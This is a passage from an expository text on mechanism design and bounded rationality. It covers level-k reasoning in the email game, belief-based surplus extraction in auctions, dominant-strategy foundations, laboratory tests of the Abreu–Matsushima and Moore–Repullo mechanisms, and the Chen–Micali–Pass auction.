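This is positive when q is below (2 − ε)/3, or 63 per cent with our numbers. In the level-k model, a level-2 Ann is certain that Bob is at level 1, so q is 1 and she holds back. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he is at level 1, so she attacks. A level-3 Ann puts the chance of facing level 1 or 2 at 72 per cent and still holds back, but there are too few players like her for the induction to continue.

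| Position | Who holds back, level-k model | Who holds back, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has received nothing | Level 1 and above | Level 1 and above |
| Ann has sent one message and received nothing | Level 2 and above | Level 3 and above |
| Bob has received one message | Level 3 and above | Nobody |
| Ann has received one message | Level 4 and above | Nobody |

In the level-k model, one more level attacks with each further message, but however many messages arrive, some higher level will hold back. In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone attacks after receiving one message. Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is always enough to make everyone attack if players at higher and higher levels don't become too sure that their opponent is just below them. A finite number is still enough when just under a third of the players have unlimited reasoning ability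 and know how common they are. So even people who could follow the induction to the end may attack, because they doubt that others will follow it.

This conclusion depends on how level-0 generals are assumed to behave. If they never attack, nobody does. If they toss a coin, as level-0 players do in many applications, level-1 generals don't attack, and neither do generals at higher levels. Strzalecki's result holds only if level-0 generals attack more than two-thirds of the time, or at least do so once they have received enough messages.

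The experimental evidence supports the model when players are inexperienced. Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the email game with a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds, very few people chose not to attack, and everyone attacked after six or more messages. As people gained experience, they wanted more messages before they would attack, until they wanted more than the cap allowed. They may have learned that others reasoned further than they had thought, or begun to reason further themselves. Either way, a designer can't assume that a mechanism that works the first time will keep working.

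Heifetz and Kets answer the structure theorem more directly. In their model, a person of depth k has beliefs only up to order k. Someone of depth 1 has a view about the payoffs but thinks the other player might do anything. Suppose Ann and Bob are deciding whether to invest. The payoffs are the same as in Weinstein and Yildiz's attack game, and θ is either 2 or −1. If Ann thinks the two values equally likely, investing earns her 0.5 on average if Bob invests and −0.5 if he doesn't. At depth 1, she can justify either choice. At depth 2, if she believes that Bob is at depth 1 and that he also thinks the values equally likely, she can still justify either choice, because he might do either. The same is true at depth 3, and so on.

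The same is true of an Ann with unlimited depth who believes that Bob's depth is finite, or who believes that his is unlimited but that he thinks hers is finite. Heifetz and Kets show that people can believe in one another's unlimited depth up to any finite order and still have several rationalizable actions, and that small changes in their beliefs don't eliminate any of them. The structure theorem requires a chain of beliefs that ends with someone for whom one action is dominant, but here the last person in the chain has no beliefs at the order where the decisive suspicion is needed. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to cases where limited depth is only an "extremely remote rumor".

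Heifetz and Kets assume that an observer who studies beliefs closely enough could distinguish a person who has stopped reasoning from one who has gone a step further. If the observer can't, the theorem regains some of its force. Their result also doesn't favour any particular outcome, because in the models they construct, every equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers their own action survives small errors, including equilibria the designer doesn't want. The designer can now use a further criterion to choose among equilibria, but still has to justify it.

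### Wilson's criticism and the seller who bets on beliefs

Two years before the email game appeared, the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for treating too much as common knowledge. He argued that participants in an auction do all know its rules, but don't all know what probability one bidder assigns to another's preferences. He wanted theorists to weaken such assumptions step by step, an aim economists now call the Wilson doctrine.

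Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had by then begun to show, in work published in 1985 and 1988, how much a seller could gain from exactly these assumptions. Suppose two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 40. Both values are low with probability 0.4, both are high with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A bidder therefore thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival's value is the same as their own. The seller asks for their values and applies these rules:

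| Reports | Who gets the object | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Coin toss | 10 |
| One high, one low | The high bidder | 25 |
| Both high | Coin toss | 40 |

Reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. The only lie that needs checking is a high-value bidder reporting a low value. Against a low rival, this gives an even chance of gaining 30, which is worth 15 on average, but reporting truthfully also earns 40 − 25 = 15. Against a high rival, neither report earns anything. The seller's average revenue is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 40 = 25. The object is worth 28 on average to the bidder who gets it, so the bidders together keep an average of 3.

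The seller can also take this gain by adding a bet. Everyone who enters the auction must pay 4 if the rival reports a high value and receives 1 if the rival reports a low one. A low-value bidder expects to pay 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. A high-value bidder expects to pay 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3, which equals their expected gain from the auction. Bidders can't change the terms of the bet with their own reports, so they still do best by reporting honestly, and the seller now collects the full 28.

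The bet separates the bidders because their values affect what they believe about each other. Crémer and McLean's method works whenever no type of a bidder has beliefs about the other bidders that are a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types. Most correlated distributions satisfy this condition, but the seller must also know the beliefs precisely. If a low-value bidder thinks the chance of a high rival is 30 per cent instead of 20, the bet costs 0.5 on average and the bidder stays away. If a high-value bidder thinks it is 90 per cent instead of 80, that bidder expects to lose 2 by entering.

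The stakes also grow as the correlation weakens. Suppose each bidder thinks the rival has the same value with probability 0.51. In the bet that takes all the surplus in the same auction, a bidder pays about 187 if the rival's value is high and receives about 180 if it is low. The object is worth at most 40, so few people would accept that gamble.

Even a seller who knows everyone's beliefs can't use bets to distinguish two bidders who have the same beliefs but different values. *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (De Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2021) lists studies by Zvika Neeman and Aviad Heifetz that test whether full extraction still holds when bidders' knowledge changes, and similar work on the multi-stage mechanisms of John Moore and Rafael Repullo.

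### Rules that work for every belief hierarchy

A designer who takes Wilson's criticism seriously might look for a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium whatever the participants believe about each other, at every order. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), asked when this demand reduces to a simpler condition, ex post incentive compatibility. This condition requires that no participant would regret telling the truth after learning everyone else's private information, as long as the others were truthful too. If f is the social choice function and θᵢ is the part of participant i's information that affects payoffs, then

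uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) for every θ and every false report θ′ᵢ.

If the ex post condition holds, honesty is a best response whatever information the others have, and therefore also on average under any beliefs. Conversely, a rule that works for every belief hierarchy has to work for a person who is certain that the others' information is θ₋ᵢ, since the possible hierarchies include such certainty. This is true for every possible θ₋ᵢ, and these requirements together are the ex post condition.

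Ex post incentive compatibility removes the need for beliefs about other people's information, but not for beliefs about their behaviour. In Avery and Kagel's auction, for example, an object is worth the sum of two bidders' signals, and in equilibrium each bids twice their own signal. A bidder with signal x who beats a rival with signal y pays 2y for an object worth x + y, which is profitable exactly when x is above y. Neither bidder would want to change their bid after seeing the other's signal, so beliefs about signals don't matter at any order. But the bidder still has to trust that the rival is bidding 2y. Against a level-1 rival who bids y + 2.5, the best response is the all-or-nothing bid described earlier.

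When each person's payoff depends only on their own information, as in most simple auctions, people also don't need to believe that others will report truthfully. Any report the others could make would be truthful for some information they might have had, so a truthful report that is best against all truthful reports is best against all reports. Bergemann and Morris point out that the ex post condition is then the same as requiring truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy.

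Their equivalence holds in what they call separable environments. These include cases where the designer wants one specific outcome for each combination of payoff-relevant information, and cases where money enters payoffs additively and the designer can set any payments. The equivalence can fail when the designer would accept several outcomes, because the choice among them may then depend on participants' beliefs. It can also fail when payments have to balance, so that whatever one person pays another receives. A rule that adapts to beliefs may then work for every belief hierarchy, even if no ex post incentive compatible rule exists.

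### The worst-case argument for dominant strategies

A seller who wants to maximise revenue could ask bidders about their beliefs as well as their values and adjust the auction to the answers, because the seller isn't committed to one outcome for each combination of values. Chung and Ely (2007) point out in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* that avoiding common-knowledge assumptions doesn't obviously lead to a simpler auction, and they look for a reason why it should.

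Chung and Ely's seller has an estimate of how the bidders' values are distributed but no idea what the bidders believe about each other. Zhang and Zhou (2025) also argue that some sources of uncertainty are too complex for policymakers to form beliefs about. The seller judges each auction by its lowest average revenue across all the beliefs the bidders might have. By that standard, no auction does better than the best dominant-strategy one, as Rachkov explains in a doctoral thesis. Under a regularity condition, Chung and Ely prove the stronger result that one particular set of beliefs is enough to make the dominant-strategy auction optimal.

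In the two-bidder example, the auction without the bet earns 25 whatever the bidders believe, and no other dominant-strategy auction earns more. Now suppose high-value bidders still think there is an 80 per cent chance that their rival's value is high, but low-value bidders think the chance is 50 per cent. To keep low-value bidders in the auction, the seller could offer a bet in which everyone pays 5 if the rival's value is high and receives 5 if it is low. Low-value bidders consider this fair, and high-value bidders expect to pay 3, as before. But the seller estimates that a low-value bidder's rival also has a low value 80 per cent of the time, so the seller expects to lose 3 to each low-value bidder and gain 3 from each high-value one. Half the bidders are of each kind, so revenue stays at 25. No other mechanism earns more under these beliefs, so no mechanism can guarantee more than 25.

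The regularity condition requires, roughly, that a bidder with a higher value is always a more profitable customer, whatever the others' values are. Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, extend the argument beyond single-object auctions with a condition they call a uniform shortest-path tree, which requires that the false reports the designer has to guard against follow the same pattern whatever the other participants report. In a single-object auction, for example, the main temptation is always to imitate someone with a slightly lower value. Yamashita and Zhu (2017), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, obtain similar results for ex post mechanisms when one bidder's information affects another's payoffs, provided that this interdependence is only cardinal, meaning that it can change how strongly people prefer one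 outcome to another but not which one they prefer.

The worst-case argument shows that no other auction guarantees the seller more, but other auctions may guarantee as much and sometimes earn more. Suppose two bidders disagree about a third bidder's value. The seller could run the dominant-strategy auction, let the two of them bet on the third bidder's report and charge a small fee. If nobody wants to bet, the seller loses nothing. Such side bets are central to the objection in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms (2019)*, a comment on Chung and Ely's paper. A seller who cares only about the worst case has no reason to refuse the extra income, so caution about beliefs can justify offering a dominant-strategy auction but doesn't justify offering only that.

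## Mechanisms that need many steps, and how they performed

Some mechanisms can produce almost any outcome a designer wants, but only if participants follow a chain of reasoning to its end. In 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima published the best-known one based on iterated dominance. In another, which John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988, participants move in turn and have to think ahead. When researchers tested these mechanisms in the laboratory, most people responded sensibly to their immediate incentives, but the outcomes often differed from the theory's predictions.

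### How the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism works

Many games have several equilibria, and players may settle on one that the designer doesn't want. To prevent this, Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism splits the decision into many small pieces and fines whoever is first to depart from the desired choice. In its general form, the mechanism can approximate almost any social choice function as closely as the designer likes.

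Katok, Sefton and Yavas tested a version with ten pieces in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (2002). In the original game, two players each choose a or b. They get 200 points each if both choose b, 100 each if both choose a, and nothing if their choices differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria. The players would naturally prefer b, but the designer wants them to choose a, which makes this a hard test.

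Under the mechanism, each player submits a list of ten choices without seeing the other's list. The computer compares the lists position by position and pays a tenth of the original amounts each time, so each player earns 20 points when both chose b and 10 when both chose a. The player whose first b comes earlier pays a fine of 50. If their first b's are in the same position, both pay the fine.

Suppose a player has filled in the last nine positions and is deciding what to put in the first. The table shows the points at stake.

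| Other player's first choice | Starting with b | Starting with a |
|---|---|---|
| b | 20 − 50 = −30 | 0, and no fine |
| a | 0 − 50 = −50 | 10, or 10 − 50 = −40 if a fine comes later |

Starting with a is better by at least 10 points whatever the other player does, so the first round of iterated dominance rules out every list that starts with b. A player who is sure that the other won't start with b can make the same comparison for the second position, then the third, and so on. After ten rounds, which take tenth-order rationality, only the list of ten a's is left. Each player then earns 100 points and pays no fine. Two lists of ten b's would have earned them 150 each, even after the fine.

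The argument works whenever the fine is larger than the payoff from one pair of b's, which is 200 divided by the number of pieces. With 100 pieces, a fine of 3 points is enough. A designer can make the fine as small as they like by splitting the game into more pieces, but each extra piece adds another round of reasoning.

### The dispute of 1992

In the same year, Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal objected that real players wouldn't follow the argument. In a similar game with 100 pieces, they expected players to "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", meaning the outcome that pays both players more. Abreu and Matsushima, who also had no data, replied that their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would do reasonably well, and that a designer could explain to participants how it works.

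Sefton and Yavaş (1996) tested the mechanism in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*. In their first game, each player got 480 points if both chose red and 240 if both chose blue, and the designer wanted blue. Without the mechanism, players chose red 22 times out of 24. Sefton and Yavaş then added a fine of 90 for the earliest red and ran sessions with 4, 8 and 12 pieces. Each session had 30 students, who played 14 rounds for money and met a new opponent each round.

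A pair of reds was worth 120 points with four pieces, 60 with eight and 40 with twelve. The fine was therefore large enough to make all-blue the only surviving list with eight or twelve pieces, but not with four. More pieces should have produced more blue if Abreu and Matsushima were right, whereas Glazer and Rosenthal's view implied that the extra pieces would only add positions beyond the point where players stopped reasoning.

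The results were closer to what Glazer and Rosenthal expected. Almost everyone started with blue, switched to red and never switched back. On average, they switched after about three or four blues, however long the list was. With eight or twelve pieces, only about one list in thirty was entirely blue in the last seven rounds, and players showed no sign of learning to list more blues before switching. With four pieces, where the theory doesn't guarantee anything, 29 of the 30 students submitted an all-blue list in the last round.

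The four-piece session casts some doubt on the conclusion that people carried out three or four rounds of iterated dominance. Starting with red isn't a dominated choice there, because a player whose opponent also starts with red earns more from the matching pair than the fine takes away. Yet 97 per cent of the lists in that session contained some blue, about the same as in the longer games. Some players may have just wanted to put off a choice that could lose them 90 points. If so, three or four overestimates how many rounds they reasoned through.

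In the second game, blue was the best outcome for both players but red was the safer choice. Neither side of the dispute had doubted that the mechanism would work in such a game. The fine was now 160 points, again large enough with eight or twelve pieces but not with four. This time the longer list helped. With twelve pieces, 38 per cent of lists were all blue. With eight, the number of all-blue lists fell from 11 out of 30 in the first round to none in the last. But the four-piece session still had the highest share, at 43 per cent.

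Abreu and Matsushima had proposed explaining the logic of the mechanism to participants, but Sefton and Yavaş didn't do so because they worried that students would take an explanation as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. They also point out that a player who understands the logic must also believe that the other player understands it. An explanation would probably be more persuasive in the second game, where a designer can truthfully tell players that the fine helps them earn as much as possible.

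### Following the argument to the end can be expensive

In the ten-piece game, a player can lose points by reasoning further than the opponent. If the opponent submits three a's followed by seven b's, the best reply is four a's followed by six b's, which avoids the fine and earns 150 points. Submitting ten a's, as the theory predicts, earns 30.

More generally, the best reply to any list of a's followed by b's is to switch from a to b one position later. If level 0 chooses b throughout, a level-k player submits k a's and then b's, up to level 10. The structure resembles that of the 11–20 game, and here too an early switch may reflect either limited ability or low expectations of the opponent.

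Katok and colleagues ran five sessions of this game with business students, who first had to pass a quiz on the rules. Each student played 17 rounds, the first three for practice, against changing opponents. In the paid rounds, 95 per cent of lists started with a, so students nearly always avoided the dominated choice. But only 15 per cent of games ended with two lists of ten a's.

Students moved towards the prediction with practice. Their lists contained three or four a's on average at the beginning and mostly a's by the end. None of the 43 games in the first paid round produced the predicted outcome, compared with 30 per cent in the last round. Longer lists showed no such trend in Sefton and Yavaş's first experiment. One possible reason is that the fine was now larger relative to the value of a pair. It was two and a half times the value of a pair of b's, whereas in the earlier experiment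 it was one and a half times the value of a pair of reds with eight pieces and two and a quarter times with twelve.

As in repeated guessing games, players could reach the predicted outcome without reasoning more deeply. Someone who switches just after the point where the last few opponents switched will keep adding a's as the opponents do the same. The speed of this process varied greatly between sessions. In the last seven rounds, 59 per cent of games in one session ended as predicted, but none did in two others. The groups played under identical rules, so a designer couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

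### The Glazer–Perry version

Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry proposed a version of the mechanism in which players take turns. Player 1 chooses first, player 2 sees that choice and responds, and they continue until each has made ten choices. The last player to choose b now pays the fine of 50.

Players can solve this version by backward induction, working out the best final move and then reasoning back to the beginning. At the last move, player 2 should choose a. If player 1 has just chosen b, another b would earn 20 points but lose 50. If player 1 has just chosen a, another a earns 10, while b earns nothing and brings the fine. Player 1 can predict this and should also choose a in the tenth position, so player 2 should choose a in the ninth, and so on back through all twenty moves.

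Glazer and Perry thought their sequential version would be more intuitive and easier to understand than the original. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein had reason to expect the same of such games, because the order of moves can show players the order in which to compare their options. Katok and colleagues tested the idea in five more sessions and found no support for it. Second movers avoided a dominated final choice 98 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of games ended with a's throughout. That share rose from 7 per cent in the first paid round to 18 per cent in the last. The gain was smaller than in the simultaneous version, but most differences between the two versions were not statistically significant.

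In the Glazer–Perry game, players typically began with b's and switched to a's near the end. They seem to have understood the last few moves but not how these affected the early ones. Taking turns helped some people in Jin's ring games, where seeing another player's move removed one step of reasoning. It doesn't shorten the reasoning for player 1 in the Glazer–Perry game, who still has to think through nineteen later choices before making the first one.

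### The Moore–Repullo mechanism

Moore and Repullo also used backward induction, but their mechanism can be much shorter. Its best-known application is a contract between a buyer and a seller who can both see the quality of a good but can't prove it in court. Suppose they know the good will be worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and want to agree in advance on a price of half its value. A court can't enforce a price that depends on the actual value, but it can enforce one that depends on the value the buyer announces.

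The difficulty is to keep the buyer honest. In the version that Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, there are three stages:

1. The buyer announces a high or a low value. If the seller accepts this, they trade at 35 or 10.
2. The seller may instead challenge the announcement, in which case the buyer pays a fine of 25.
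3. After a challenge, the buyer may buy the good at a new price, which is 75 if the announcement was high and 25 if it was low. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives this price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller pays 25 as well.

The table shows what each side earns when the good is really worth 70.

| Announcement | What follows | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
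| High (true) | No challenge | 35 | 35 |
| High (true) | Challenge, buyer accepts the new price | −30 | 100 |
| High (true) | Challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Low (a lie) | No challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Low (a lie) | Challenge, buyer accepts the new price | 20 | 50 |
| Low (a lie) | Challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

A buyer who has lied should accept the new price, since 20 is better than −25. A truthful buyer should refuse it, since −25 is better than −30. A seller who expects this will challenge a lie, to earn 50 instead of 10, but not a truthful report, to earn 35 instead of −25. The buyer therefore expects 35 from telling the truth and 20 from lying, and tells the truth. This takes third-order rationality, because the buyer has to trust the seller to respond sensibly and to expect the buyer to do the same.

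Similar mechanisms can implement almost any social choice function, so they became important in a debate about why firms exist. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership of assets matters because contracts can't cover facts that a court can't verify. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that a three-stage mechanism could get around this problem. But firms hardly ever use such mechanisms, and economists wanted to know why.

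### What a little uncertainty does in theory

One answer is that honesty stops being an equilibrium if there is any doubt about the value. Suppose the buyer and seller each privately receive a signal of the value that is almost always right, and both report honestly. A buyer who sees a low signal announces a low value, and the seller then challenges the announcement. An honest seller challenges only after seeing a high signal, so one of the two signals must be wrong. The buyer has no reason to trust one signal more than the other and therefore expects the good to be worth 45 on average. Since the new price is only 25, the buyer accepts it.

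But a seller who has seen a low signal can predict this. Challenging an honest announcement would earn the seller 50 instead of 10, so sellers would constantly challenge honest buyers, and the supposed equilibrium would not hold. The argument works however small the error is, so, as in the email game, a tiny amount of doubt overturns a prediction that relies on common knowledge. Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden, in *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Holdup Problem*, showed that truth-telling can fail to hold even approximately as the uncertainty shrinks to zero, and that many other multi-stage mechanisms share this weakness. They published the full theory with Takashi Kunimoto and Olivier Tercieux in 2012.

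### Buyers who don't trust the seller

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues chose a mechanism with only two steps of backward induction because people had done so badly in the longer Abreu–Matsushima games. Their main experiment had 348 students in Melbourne, who each played 20 rounds as either a buyer or a seller. In ten rounds, both sides knew the value for certain.

In these rounds, the later stages worked almost perfectly. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies but only 4 per cent of truthful high announcements. Buyers accepted the new price more than 90 per cent of the time after a lie and never after a truthful high announcement. Even so, buyers announced a low value 31 per cent of the time when the value was high. The rate was still about 24 per cent in the last four of these rounds, although sellers challenged lies increasingly often.

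Aghion and colleagues ran further sessions with 90 people to learn what buyers believed, and paid them for accurate estimates of how often sellers would challenge. We can use the average estimates to calculate what a buyer would expect to earn when the value is high.

| | Challenge after the truth | Challenge after a lie | Expected from the truth | Expected from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers believed | 30% | 59% | 17 | 37 |
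| What sellers did | 9% | 85% | 30 | 26 |

Buyers earned slightly more by telling the truth, but most believed they would earn more by lying. In 73 per cent of cases, even buyers who told the truth held beliefs under which a lie would have earned more. They apparently told the truth because they preferred to be honest, and the mechanism's incentives had little influence.

People had no trouble with the steps once they reached them, but they doubted that others would manage theirs, which is a different failure from the one in the ten-piece game. Even a buyer who is certain that a lie will be challenged should lie if the chance of a wrongful challenge is above 25 per cent, because the lie guarantees 20 while a challenged truth loses 25. Experience doesn't easily correct the fear of wrongful challenges, because someone who always lies never finds out what happens to people who tell the truth.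 About 27 per cent of the buyers in the additional sessions lied nearly all the time, and they accounted for almost two-thirds of the lies.

A change to the rules showed that the fear was a cause of the lying. In a draft of the same paper, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) report sessions in which sellers couldn't challenge a high announcement. When buyers knew the value for certain and had already played ten rounds under uncertainty, lies fell to 7 per cent. Removing this unnecessary branch reduced lying more than several rounds of experience did. However, the shorter mechanism works only if the private information affects just one side's preferences, or if the two sides' preferences always change together.

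In the other ten rounds of the main experiment, each side saw a coloured ball that signalled the value correctly 90 or 95 per cent of the time. The share of buyers who announced a low value after a high signal rose to 46 per cent when 5 per cent of signals were wrong, and to 52 per cent when 10 per cent were wrong. Aghion and colleagues found about as much lying in sessions where the signal was wrong only 1 per cent of the time as when it was wrong 5 per cent of the time, which strongly supports the idea that small doubts have large effects.

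Their data also show the chain of events the theory describes. With 5 per cent errors, sellers who had seen a low signal challenged 21 per cent of low announcements, compared with 5 per cent when there was no uncertainty. Buyers with a low signal accepted 28 per cent of the resulting offers, up from 2 per cent. But if people care only about money, the most plausible equilibrium has sellers making false challenges while buyers remain honest. Aghion and colleagues can explain buyers' extra lies only by assuming that some buyers would punish a seller for challenging them.

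### Buyers who retaliate

A mechanism that everyone understands can still fail if participants want to punish each other. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that large fines lead buyers to retaliate against sellers who make legitimate challenges. Their experiment had the same three stages, but with many possible values and fines of 250 on each side.

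Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, work through a case in which the good is worth 260 and the buyer announces 240. This small lie lowers the price from 190 to 175. If the seller challenges it, the buyer pays 250 and can then buy the good at 245. Accepting makes the buyer 15 better off than refusing, but refusing leaves the seller with −250 instead of 495. An angry buyer can therefore reduce the seller's payoff by 745 by giving up 15.

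Buyers refused very often, and sellers challenged only about 20 per cent of small lies. Not challenging made sense for sellers, since letting a small lie pass was worth 175 to them and a challenge would probably lose them 250. Buyers in turn regularly told small lies.

More reasoning wouldn't have helped here. At the last stage, the buyer has nobody left to predict, so refusing isn't a mistake about anyone else. The seller is right to expect the refusal, and the buyer is right to expect that the seller won't dare to challenge. If the buyer wants revenge, each further step of correct reasoning leads away from truthful reporting. A designer who saw only the lies might blame limited depth of reasoning and explain the rules more clearly, which could easily make things worse.

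The size of the fines explains why retaliation was so much rarer in the Melbourne experiment. A buyer who lied and then refused the new price gave up 45 to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents for every dollar the seller lost. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates from related experiments that people will give up between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from someone who has made a legitimate challenge. They deliberately set the cost of retaliation above that range.

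Fehr and colleagues prove that no choice of fines and prices makes this kind of three-stage mechanism work for every population. As long as the price depends on the buyer's value, the mechanism will fail if buyers are vengeful enough and sellers are not. They therefore redesign it to use the seller's anger as well. The buyer and seller now announce the value at the same time. If their announcements match, they trade at the corresponding price. If not, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge the buyer.

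An honest seller who faces a lying buyer has already lost money because of the lie, and so has a reason to retaliate. The seller also has less to lose by challenging, since the fine is gone whether or not the buyer accepts the new price. With the same fines and values as before, a seller who expects a refusal gives up 175 by challenging, compared with 425 under the original rules. The challenge costs the lying buyer 335 under both sets of rules, so the seller need only be willing to pay 52 cents for each dollar of punishment, down from $1.27.

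Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade under the new rules. But the redesign has a weakness, because the seller no longer just reacts to the buyer's announcement. If each side expects the other to announce 240 when the value is 260, both may do so, and the trade goes ahead at the wrong price. Fehr and colleagues give an example in which this is an equilibrium under the new rules but not under the old ones.

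### Using honesty to shorten the chain

Many buyers in Melbourne told the truth even though they expected to lose by doing so. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) shows how a designer could use such a preference for honesty, even a very weak one, to reduce the reasoning required to two rounds of iterated dominance.

Under their idea, the buyer and seller of the good worth 70 or 20 would report its value at the same time, and the buyer's report alone would determine the price. If the reports differed, the buyer would pay a fine of, say, 30 to a third party. The seller's report has no effect on what the seller earns, so even a slight preference for honesty makes telling the truth the seller's dominant strategy. A buyer who expects an honest report from the seller could save 25 by lying about a high value but would then be fined 30, so the buyer's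 best response is also to tell the truth.

The buyer needs only second-order rationality and some confidence that the seller prefers to be honest. Kartik and colleagues point out that the prediction also holds under small amounts of uncertainty, unlike predictions that depend on backward induction. They prove that the method works for any social choice function if the designer can punish one participant without affecting another who prefers honesty. The designer can usually do this with a large enough fine.

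Fehr and colleagues' results suggest how the mechanism might fail. The seller can make the buyer pay the fine just by misreporting, which costs the seller nothing, so a weak preference for honesty may not stop a seller who is annoyed with the buyer.

### The simultaneous report mechanism

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, tried to avoid these problems with a two-stage mechanism. It replaces the sequence of announcement and challenge with simultaneous reports, and under complete information it can fully implement any social choice function.

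The mechanism also relies on initial rationalizability, a weaker assumption about how people reason than backward induction. Participants are rational and, before play begins, believe that the others are rational, that the others believe this too, and so on. If someone then does something unexpected, the others may draw any conclusion about that person. Backward induction requires players to keep expecting rational behaviour from someone who has just departed from it. In the Moore–Repullo mechanism, for example, a seller who has just seen the buyer tell a pointless lie must still trust that buyer to respond sensibly to a challenge.

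Chen, Holden and colleagues prove that their mechanism still works when participants are slightly uncertain about the facts, and argue that it also suits people who reason in various other ways. In their experiments, it was good at getting people to tell the truth, whether or not they knew the value for certain. It produced more truth-telling and more efficient outcomes than several other mechanisms from the literature. It also led both sides of a trade to invest efficiently beforehand, which was the original purpose of such contracts. Participants were willing to use the mechanism when given the choice.

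## What a seller can gain from each further layer of belief

The ten-piece Abreu–Matsushima game guarantees the designer's outcome only if the players reason all the way to the end. In 2015, Jing Chen, Silvio Micali and Rafael Pass published an auction in which the seller can benefit even if bidders reason only part of the way. If every bidder is first-order rational, the seller earns about as much as in a second-price auction, and each further order of rationality can raise the price. The seller needs to know only the number of bidders and an upper limit on the object's value, whereas Crémer and McLean's seller had to know the bidders' beliefs exactly to profit from them.

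When Chen, Micali and Pass first described the idea in *Epistemic Implementation and The Arbitrary-Belief Auction* (2012), they noted that earlier mechanisms relied either on second-order rationality at most or on common belief in rationality. As far as they knew, it was unclear whether a designer could achieve more with fifth-order rational players than with fourth-order ones.

### What a bidder is certain of

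Beliefs in this model are possibilistic, meaning that each bidder has a set of cases they consider possible but assigns no probabilities to them. A case specifies what the other bidders think the object is worth and which cases they consider possible in turn. Bidders may be wrong, and their beliefs may contradict one another.

Chen and colleagues summarise each layer of a bidder's beliefs with one number, the guaranteed value g. A bidder's g₀ is their own value for the object. Their g₁ is the highest amount v for which they are certain that somebody, perhaps themselves, values the object at v or more. Their g₂ is the highest amount for which they are certain that somebody is certain of this, and so on. To find gₖ, take the highest gₖ₋₁ of any bidder in each case that the bidder considers possible, then take the lowest of these numbers:

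gₖ = min (over possible cases) of max (over all bidders) of gₖ₋₁

The revenue benchmark Gₖ is the second-highest gₖ among the bidders, because it takes two of them to push up the price. G₀ is therefore the second-highest value, which is what a second-price auction earns. The benchmarks never fall as k rises, so G₀ ≤ G₁ ≤ G₂ and so on.

In *Better Outcomes from More Rationality*, Chen, Micali and Pass give an example with three bidders, whom we call Ann, Bob and Carla, who value an object at 3, 1 and 5. Ann thinks that Bob's and Carla's values are either 7 and 4 or 0 and 9. In both cases somebody values the object at 7 or more, so her g₁ is 7. Bob and Carla know everyone's true values, so their g₁ is only 5. But they also know what Ann believes, so their g₂ is 7.

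| | Ann | Bob | Carla | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | 3 | 1 | 5 | G₀ = 3 |
| g₁ | 7 | 5 | 5 | G₁ = 5 |
| g₂ | 10 | 7 | 7 | G₂ = 7 |

Ann's g₂ is 10 because, in every case she considers possible, one of the others is certain of at least that much. G₂ is higher than the 5 that Carla, the highest bidder, would pay. This is possible only because Ann is mistaken.

### Paying for rumours

The auction adds small payments to a second-price auction:

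1. Each bidder announces a value v and a belief level ℓ, which is the number of layers of belief behind the announced value. Both are whole numbers, and everyone announces at the same time.
2. The bidder with the highest value wins. If two bidders announce the same value, the one with the lower belief level wins, and a fixed order settles any remaining ties.
3. The winner pays the highest value that anyone else announced.
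4. Every bidder, including the losers, receives a reward.

With n bidders, the reward is

(ε/2n) × [1 + v/(1 + v) − ℓ/((1 + ℓ)(1 + v)²)]

where ε is the most the seller is willing to spend on rewards altogether. The reward rises with the announced value and falls with the belief level, but raising both by 1 always increases it.

Honest bidding would be a dominant strategy if not for the rewards, which let a bidder who is sure to lose earn slightly more by announcing a higher value. This risks winning by accident at too high a price, but a bidder can reduce the risk by announcing a higher belief level, because the bidder then loses ties.

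Suppose there are two bidders, Ann and Bob. Ann values the object at 100, Bob values it at 200, and both know this. G₀ is 100, and every later benchmark is 200.

If Ann and Bob are only first-order rational, Ann announces at least 100 and Bob at least 200, both with belief level 0. The seller can count on a price of 100, minus the rewards.

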